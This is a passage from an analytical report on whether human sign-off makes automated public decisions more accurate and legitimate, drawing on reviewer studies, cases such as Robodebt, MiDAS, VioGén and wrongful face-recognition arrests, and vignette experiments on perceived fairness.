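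The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It should have refused judgment in 4% of them, awarded less in 10%, and required corrections first in 32%. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. No AI was involved in these decisions. Human reviewers with too little time can approve other people's paperwork without proper scrutiny as readily as they approve a machine's proposals.

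Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and tested it with 66 law students. The assistant suggested whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Students who used it decided correctly about 5 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unassisted students would have avoided.

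The benefit varied with the task. When a creditor's request did not match its original complaint, students with the assistant noticed 94% of the time, compared with 61% for students without it. But the assistant alone was right on that requirement slightly more often than the students who used it (93% compared with 91%), because the students rejected some valid requests.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training that day. Court staff have more experience but less than half the time, and the trial cannot show how many of the assistant's errors they would catch in four minutes. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but those might be harder to spot.

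*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's advice. With the advice, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When they had been wrong on their own, they adopted correct advice 64% of the time. When they had been right on their own, they resisted incorrect advice 65% of the time and gave up their correct answer in the remaining cases.

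When the advice came with a supporting citation, the physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The citations seem to have made them more trusting in general, not better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison groups answers by whether they had a supporting citation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

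In Los Angeles, decisions were better when citations were provided, possibly because the citations were exact quotations from the file under review, so a student could confirm in seconds that a date or an amount was there. If Keller's clerk saw the deposits quoted next to the words "undeclared income", he or she could check that they existed, but the quotation would not show whether they were income or a loan from Keller's sister.

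### Records from job centres and an insurer

From 2014, Polish job centres placed each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. A clerk asked a fixed list of questions and entered the answers. Software then calculated the profile, which the clerk could change. The digital rights group Panoptykon (2015) found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that clerks did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Critics blamed clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Spanish police officers also seldom change the risk levels assigned by VioGén, a system for domestic violence cases.

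The Polish figure is consistent with clerks rubber-stamping the profiles, but also with the profiles nearly always being right. No independent record of the correct profiles existed to check them against. The figure may also understate the clerks' influence, because they entered the answers themselves. A clerk who disagreed with a likely result could record a doubtful answer differently, and the statistics would not count that as an override.

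The best-known American figure is for the time reviewers spent on each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) examined a system at the health insurer Cigna that flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or treatments the company would pay for. Company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

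At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can even open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this is much stronger evidence of nominal sign-off than a low override rate. It does not show how many of the denials were wrong. It also does not give an override rate, because the count leaves out the flagged claims that doctors decided to pay. Cigna replied that the system was simple code-matching, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures that patients had already received. Simple matching may well be accurate, but then it is hard to see what the doctors' signatures added.

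### Reviewers who resisted

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners, unaware of the fault, saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

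Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even for reports where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors, because the screeners were making real decisions and did not know that anybody would test them.

Unlike Keller's clerk, the screeners had taken the call and could look up the family's records, so they often had good grounds for thinking a score was wrong. That knowledge could help them spot a miscalculation. But if the tool had correctly processed misleading data, for example because the authorities had watched poor families more closely for years, the screeners' records would have contained the same distortion. The study measured their resistance to miscalculated scores, not to correctly calculated scores that are still a bad guide to what will happen to a child.

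American judges also depart from risk scores quite often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges deciding on release before trial followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time. But seeing the score made no significant difference to how often they released people who then reoffended, or to how often they were needlessly strict with people who would not have. Judges would presumably have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing a score, so the 70% agreement rate is weak evidence that the score influenced them.

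In a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seem to have made good use of facts outside the score, such as aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more inclined to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

Other departures look more like selective adherence. Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced. Judges who departed from its advice tended to be more lenient because of a defendant's age, marital status or job, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences. The tool's influence also declined over the years, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were becoming dependent on it.

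*Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. That seems fair for the few risk tools that researchers have studied well. But judges have unusual independence and status, hear from both sides, and can't easily be disciplined for disagreeing with a score, so it would be risky to assume that a junior benefits clerk behaves the same way.

### What produces these results

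The EDPS (2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment failed as reviewers, even though they constantly rejected advice. The law students in Los Angeles met the standard while usually agreeing with the machine.

Whether reviewers had information that the machine lacked probably explains much of the difference. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the software used only facts about the applicants that the professionals could also see. The professionals could add only their own weighing of those facts, which often meant preferring people like themselves. The Allegheny screeners and the better judges knew things that the score left out. Reviewers who have only the machine's information can still correct a misreading, as the law students did, but they can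 seldom improve on a sound calculation.

Such information helps only reviewers who have time to look at it. The contrast between ten minutes in the Los Angeles trial and 1.2 seconds at Cigna suggests that time matters, but none of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they cannot show how much is enough. The time needed must depend on the task. Confirming a date in a court filing takes seconds, but finding out whether a deposit was a loan may take a phone call.

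Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. *Man and machine* reports that laboratory volunteers who predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and immediately found out the answer, were considerably more accurate than volunteers in studies without such feedback. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the machine's had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A benefits clerk gets feedback mainly from appeals, which show only the wrongful suspensions that somebody contests and none of the overpayments the clerk let through.

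Disagreeing with the machine is usually harder for a reviewer than agreeing with it. The EDPS also wants operators to be able to override a system without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary. The Allegheny screeners overrode the machine even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but they had strong evidence and a child's safety to consider. The same requirement might well stop a clerk with a vague doubt about a file. Ben Green, who has proposed that agencies prove human oversight works before relying on it, found with Yiling Chen that people who received algorithmic advice predicted reoffending better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. Making overrides harder could therefore improve results where the machine is good and reviewers have little to add,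 but worsen them where reviewers have information the machine lacks.

Productivity targets further discourage reviewers from disagreeing, although the evidence comes from workplaces, not experiments. In 2024 a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that her bosses had threatened to fire her for reviewing cases too slowly. Nurses, not software, had prepared those files, but the pressure works the same way on a clerk. Suppose that Keller's clerk needs ninety seconds to approve a suspension and fifteen minutes to refuse one and write down why. A clerk who refuses ten a day will finish more than two hours behind a colleague who approves them all, and the agency's productivity report will record only the delay.

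## What has happened where welfare agencies and police relied on such systems?

A hurried clerk makes mistakes one file at a time, but a fault in the software, or in the rule that managers told programmers to build into it, causes the same mistake for everybody whose records fit the pattern. To compare such cases, it helps to ask whose authority backed the system, what the software did, who signed the decisions, and what ended or corrected the mistake.

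| Case | Whose authority | What the software did | Who signed | What ended or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–19 | The welfare department | Averaged people's pay and raised debts | Usually nobody | Two court cases, then a class action |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–15 | The unemployment agency | Turned mismatches and unanswered forms into fraud findings | Often nobody | Lawsuits and a state review |
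| Home care, Arkansas, 2016–18 | The state's human services department | Set weekly hours of care | A nurse filled in the form but could not change the hours | A state court |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | The social security agency | Counted bank deposits as income | Nobody | A High Court ruling, now under appeal |
| Universal Credit reviews, UK, 2026 | The welfare department | Helps to pick claims for review | An official decides each selected claim | Still on trial |
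| WISeR, United States, from 2026 | Medicare | Screens requests for treatment | A clinician signs each refusal | Began in January 2026 |
| VioGén, Spain | The police | Rates the risk of further domestic violence | An officer, who usually keeps the rating | A revised version in 2025 |
| Face recognition, United States | The police and the courts | Proposes people who resemble a suspect | Detectives, witnesses and judges | Dropped charges and settlements |

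### How Robodebt produced debts

The evidence about Robodebt is unusually good because a Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of how the scheme worked.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned each fortnight. Tax records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services compared the tax records with what people had declared, and found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. If someone did not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as income.

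Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no earnings. His employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software averages this to $500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when he earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, it calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all, though he owes nothing. The department could then add a 10% penalty. Averaging works for people with steady pay, who seldom need benefits for part of a year.

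The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay records. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The recipient now had to go online and disprove the employer's figure, or the department would raise a debt.

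Many could not do so. The inquiries went back about five years, but the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Former recipients had often moved house and never saw a letter, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, but the department had not warned them that it would average the figure.

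From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

In most of these cases no official signed anything, because the planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Commission criticised the rigidity of the business rules, which it described as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. But a sign-off would not have fixed the main fault. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff did the work and still relied on the tax data when nobody replied. An officer who followed that rule carefully would have raised the same false debt against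 the warehouse worker.

### An authority the department never had

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed it and asked officials to work on the change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal.

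Australian law already treated a computer program's decision as that of the department's Secretary, but such a clause can give the program only the powers that the Secretary has. The Secretary could recover a debt that existed under the Act, but had no power to create one by calculation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data. The Federal Court of Australia declared that decisions relying on this averaging were "not validly made" where officials had no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady.

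Robodebt therefore had de facto authority but no right to exercise it. The letters carried the department's name, debt collectors acted on them, and the government took people's tax refunds. The government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A machine can appear to hold an authority that its institution never had. Most discussion of borrowed legitimacy assumes that the institution has the authority it delegates, and considers only whether it delegated that authority properly. Recipients had no practical way to check either point, since the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

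The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation also helped the scheme appear legitimate. It began after newspapers reported false debts in the summer of 2016–17. Officials gave the Ombudsman a new internal opinion supporting averaging. They produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed them, and gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His report of April 2017 did not address whether the scheme was legal, but found that it raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then used the Ombudsman's standing to defend the scheme, citing his report as proof that it was lawful.

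Appeals worked for the few people who used them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove income. The department corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients could not learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it.

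Two recipients stopped the scheme by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. In *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration against itself after its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had concluded that averaging was not enough to prove a debt. In November 2019, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on tax data alone.

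People still disagree about how much officials knew. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission, with far more documents, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

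The 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds and cancelled debts. The claimants' lawyers appealed against it in 2024, after the Royal Commission's findings, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the entire welfare package that included Robodebt. The Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, standard payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment will start in mid-2028.

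The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, offer a clear path to review and make their business rules available to independent experts. Publishing the averaging rule might have ended Robodebt early, because a lawyer could have compared one line of it with the Act. To address the scheme's first failure, which was not technical, the Commission also wanted budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether the law must change.

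### Fraud findings in Michigan and care hours in Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency had the power to penalise fraud. From 2013 it used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for mismatches between what claimants and their former employers had reported. When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants who did not return it, or who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, received a finding of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unreturned form is very weak evidence of that.

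The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a state review later examined about 22,000 of the findings, and 93% did not involve fraud. Before that review, an official might have taken the rise in cases as evidence that the software was very good at detecting fraud.

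Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state acknowledged nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, but staff did take part in some cases, which allows a rare comparison. Robert Charette reported the results of a fuller review in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 cases, and 85% of those fraud findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped a good deal, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Almost 10,000 people still received a false finding of fraud in cases where staff were involved.

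Lawsuits brought compensation slowly. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people more than eight years after the period under review. Michigan has since begun to use AI on applications for food aid.

Until 2016, a nurse in Arkansas visited each disabled person who received care at home and judged how many hours they needed. After that, the nurse still visited and asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. She could argue with the nurse, but the nurse had no power to change the result. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for keeping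 a person at the front of an automated decision, and in Arkansas that person had until recently made the decision.

A lawsuit over such cuts revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and had given hundreds of people the wrong hours. But the court stopped the state from using the algorithm because the department had not given proper public notice of the new rule, not because of these errors. As with Robodebt, the legal authority for using the system was defective. The Arkansas department could have fixed this by consulting the public, and might then have lawfully adopted an equally bad formula.

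### Bank deposits and hunger in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It is now worth R370 a month, less than half the cost of the food a person needs. The South African Social Security Agency awards it under regulations made by the minister for social development. People must apply online, and software then looks up their names in government databases and checks their bank accounts for money received. allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports that the agency repeats the bank check every month. Anyone who receives more than R624 is ineligible.

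The software detects deposits but not their purpose. Lawyers writing in the Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The money passes through the person's account to the undertaker, and the grant application fails. Ruth Keller's loan from her sister would cause the same problem, but she can explain the deposits on appeal. South African regulations barred applicants from offering new evidence on appeal, so an appeal largely repeated the check that had gone wrong. The government conceded in court that such appeals were too narrow.

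According to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), social grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. The digital process probably explains only part of it, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and applications fell by almost half. A later court settlement raised the limit to R624.

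The two organisations that sued cited 2021 research suggesting that old employment data alone could wrongly exclude 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million. They also alleged that the department had used these barriers to keep the number of recipients within the Treasury's budget. If that is right, the software let the government cut spending without having to announce a cut. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks, and ordered the government to accept applications in person.

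The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the department's counsel argued that its staff could never replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court changed the checks. In the High Court, the Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable available test of a person's means. It also warned that a wider grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026).

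Counsel for the other side replied that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which "ought to be a massive red flag". Nearly all appeals would fail if the first decisions were nearly all correct, but also if appeals only repeated the original test. The second explanation seems more likely for many of these appeals, given the ban on new evidence and the state of the databases.

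The department's argument about scale has some merit, because a fully manual system for 15 million people might pay late or not at all, which would also hurt hungry people. But an agency can automate approvals and still let rejected applicants explain a deposit to a person. The court had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, and the government has extended the grant to March 2028.

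### New systems that promise a human decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to the department, the model only helps officials set priorities, and a member of staff will always decide what happens to a claim. The department says it will consider alternatives if the model does badly. The reviews have already prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot learn to avoid them.

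The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, points out that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. It also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five people are reviewed unnecessarily. That figure covers reviews in general and is better read as the rate the new model has to improve on. It is not necessarily a bad rate. If randomly selected claims would contain errors in 10% of cases, the present method already finds errors about twice as often as random selection would.

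The department and its critics are partly talking about different decisions. The department promises that a person will decide whether to change a payment, while the critics are concerned with who has to undergo a review. British law already allows a computer to make the minister's decisions on Universal Credit, so the department could later narrow its promise without a new Act to authorise computer decisions.

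In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, began a six-state programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, says that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make every decision to refuse a request.

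This is a sensible place for human review, since a wrongful refusal hurts the patient and a wrongful approval costs only money. Critics mainly object that the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves through their reviews, so a clinician who approves a doubtful request reduces the employer's income. Medicare replies that it adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies' decisions, and doctors may resubmit a refused request. A medical license does not ensure careful review, since the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial were also licensed. A useful test of WISeR would be how long its clinicians spend on each file and how many refusals are upheld on appeal.

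### Choosing whom to investigate

An agency uses power over someone when it picks them for investigation, even if it later finds nothing wrong. Keller would have to collect bank statements, explain her sister's loan to a stranger and perhaps miss a day's work, while other people on the same benefit with the same kind of deposits would not.

Software can select cases unfairly even if each case is then reviewed fairly. Suppose 5% of claims in each of two groups contain an error. If the software picks three quarters of the claims it sends for review from one group, that group will make up three quarters of the people who lose benefits, even though every decision is correct.

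The records may then mislead the next model. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims, and officials review 1,000 from the first and 200 from the second, chosen at random within each group. They find 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If a developer counts every unreviewed claim as correct, the model will be trained on error rates of 0.5% and 0.1% and will treat the first group as five times as risky. Using only the reviewed claims would give a rate of 5% for both. Claimants cannot see the technical choices that determine whether the British model avoids this mistake. If the department reviewed some claims at random and published the results by group, outsiders could judge the model without learning the criteria the department wants to protect.

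People can seldom appeal against being selected, so a rule that protects them only at the final decision will leave most of a ranking system's power unchecked.

### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers a set of questions about the case, and software called VioGén rates the risk of another attack. The rating determines how much protection she gets, from an occasional phone call to constant surveillance. Officers may raise it if they think the danger is greater, but research from 2014, which AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020, found that they left the automatic rating unchanged in 95% of cases.

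In 2024 Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in The New York Times that VioGén had rated Lobna Hemid as low risk after her husband beat her. The police sent her home, and he killed her seven weeks later. The reporters also described a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had put in its two lowest risk categories.

Most women in the system have one of the two lowest ratings, so many deaths will occur among them even if their individual risk is lower. The 55 deaths therefore do not show by themselves that the scores are worthless. The 95% is equally ambiguous, for the reasons that applied to the Polish job centres. But when an officer accepts a low rating, the woman gets fewer visits, which leaves fewer chances to notice that the rating was wrong. Spanish officials make a fair point that without the system they would have to allocate limited protection with less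 information. Nobody has run a trial that compares VioGén with officers' unaided judgment. In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced a revised version without the lowest category, so every woman in the system now receives some protection.

### When a lead becomes an arrest

American police forces generally say that a face-recognition match is only a lead. The report that named Robert Williams stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him anyway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

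Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in June 2020 that the state police ran a blurred still from the shop's video through their software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. A detective put that photograph in a line-up with five others. The witness was a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant.

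Nearly all of the case against Williams depended on the face-recognition match, even though on paper the software, a detective, a witness and a court had all pointed to him. Face-recognition software searches a large collection of photographs for the people who look most like the person in an image. If the thief is not in the collection, it returns innocent people who resemble the thief. A witness who then sees one of these lookalikes beside five random strangers will naturally pick the lookalike. The line-up therefore only confirmed that the software had found a similar face. It would have been a real check if the police had suspected Williams for some other reason, such as his phone's location.

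In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Of 23 police departments with detailed records, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Basic checks, such as asking for an alibi, would have cleared some of the eight. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases, because other wrongful arrests may not have become known and police do not publish how many matches led them to the right person.

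Witnesses also make many mistakes without face recognition. In a 2020 review of line-ups in real investigations, Gary Wells and colleagues found that witnesses picked the suspect about 41% of the time and a stand-in known to be innocent about 24% of the time. So more than a third of those who picked anyone picked a known innocent. Face recognition might reduce such mistakes if police used it to find suspects and then looked for another kind of evidence. When they combine it with a line-up, both the software's errors and the witness's can affect the result.

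Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from a match. The second rule matters more, because a department that banned only arrests "based solely" on software could have defended Williams's arrest by truthfully saying that a witness had identified him.

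### Where software did better than officials

These cases are a poor guide to how often software fails, because systems that work without trouble rarely attract the lawsuits and inquiries that scandals do. Officials also make many mistakes without software, as the court staff did in the Los Angeles debt cases.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges had released many defendants whom an algorithm rated as very risky and jailed others whom it rated as safe. In a simulation, following the algorithm could have cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without more crime. These figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they assume that judges always follow the algorithm. In the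 field trial of pretrial scores described earlier, judges who saw a score did not make significantly better decisions.

A randomised trial in child protection offers more direct evidence. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran it in Colorado, where some of the teams that decide whether to investigate reports of abuse could see an algorithm's risk score. Children whose cases went to those teams later suffered fewer injuries that needed hospital care. The teams discussed each report together and could weigh details the algorithm had not used, instead of simply following the score. An officer with a VioGén questionnaire or a clerk with ninety seconds per file has much less chance to discuss a case or weigh such details.

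## Does a human signature make people accept the decision?

Most of the people in those cases objected because the decisions were wrong. A separate question is whether Ruth Keller would accept her suspension more readily if a clerk had signed it. Researchers usually measure perceived legitimacy with vignette experiments.

### Signed and unsigned letters

In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short description of a decision, differing in who made it. Each participant reads and rates one version, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their ratings clearly differ, the wording is almost certainly the cause.

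Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, came close to testing Keller's letter. They showed 4,250 Germans official letters about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw unsigned letters that began by stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7. The unsigned letters scored 0.42 points lower on average.

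The letters also differed in how much they explained. Some gave no reasons, some said only that the authority had applied the relevant regulations, and others explained the individual case, for instance by saying that the daycare centres a mother had chosen were full. Automated letters scored 0.58 points lower than signed ones when neither gave reasons, but only about 0.2 lower when both explained the individual case. An automated letter with an individual explanation scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. If Keller reacted like these participants, she would think better of an automated letter that mentioned the deposits than of a signed one that explained nothing.

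The experiment cannot show how much the signature itself contributed, because the signed letters also lacked the sentence about automation, as Keller's does.

### How much human involvement people want

Five years ago, most such studies compared a human decision-maker with a machine. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) added two arrangements in between. Its 1,598 American participants read about police searching everyone in a small area for weapons, a school board admitting pupils, and an immigration officer choosing where refugees should live. They rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7 without learning its outcome.

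| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human, who always studies the case as well as the machine's assessment | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human, who usually relies on the machine alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| The machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

These differences are small. A person picked at random from the top row would have given a higher rating than one picked at random from the bottom row about six times in ten, counting ties as half. If there were no difference, it would be five in ten.

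In the third row, which matters most for sign-off, participants knew that the official usually relied on the machine and only sometimes studied a case. Their ratings still did not differ significantly from those for a human working alone. This is discouraging for people who want the public to insist on careful review.

Participants preferred the first arrangement partly because they expected it to be more accurate. They expected the machine to be about as accurate as a human alone, so accuracy does not explain why they liked the machine least.

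A later experiment by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a larger effect. It asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system evaluated a reported property and its output triggered a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the system's output and then decided. The civil servant's involvement raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. It also accounted for about 32% of the variation in participants' ratings of the decision-maker's ability and 24% in their ratings of its integrity.

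Two earlier studies, in which a person only supervised the system, found no significant difference from full automation. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people value a human who actively judges the case. The gap between the first and third rows of the table supports this explanation, but their experiment did not include a passive supervisor, and its methods differed from those of the earlier studies in other ways.

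Adding AI to a human decision seems to reduce acceptance only slightly. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Participants thought citizens' views counted slightly more when politicians decided without AI, but their ratings of the quality of the procedure and its results did not detectably differ. Presenting energy supply as a security threat did not significantly change these judgments. However, the decision concerned public policy, and people may feel differently about one that stops their own rent money.

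### Quarantined by an official or by an app

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China's Health Code app rated people's infection risk and helped decide who had to quarantine, though officials could intervene. *Power in the Loop*, a paper presented in 2026, examined how people judged a quarantine decision when they were confident they posed no risk. It compared a decision by a big-data model alone with the same decision when officials were involved.

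People were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part, even after the researchers allowed for trust in local and central government. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration, which limits access to services in cities, were more likely than others to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. The published abstract gives neither the number of respondents nor the size of the effect, so the study is evidence only of the effect's direction.

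*Power in the Loop* suggests that disadvantaged groups expected officials to treat them worse, while party members expected to benefit from connections and flexibility. People had reason to suspect officials. Thornton reports that in 2022 people accused the Zhengzhou authorities of using health codes to stifle dissent. One resident, whose code had wrongly changed for three days, filed a petition, and the city's discipline inspectors later removed an official from office.

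The group differences fit this explanation but do not prove it. Or people may forgive software for a mistake more easily than they forgive an official who had a chance to correct it. In that case, the same effect could appear in a democracy whenever someone is sure a decision is wrong. Keller knows her deposits were a loan, so a letter assuring her that an officer had reviewed her file might make her angrier.

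Fear of criticising the state could also have distorted the answers, but it would probably have made people more reluctant to call an official's decision unreasonable, which is the opposite of the result.

### Why the results point in different directions

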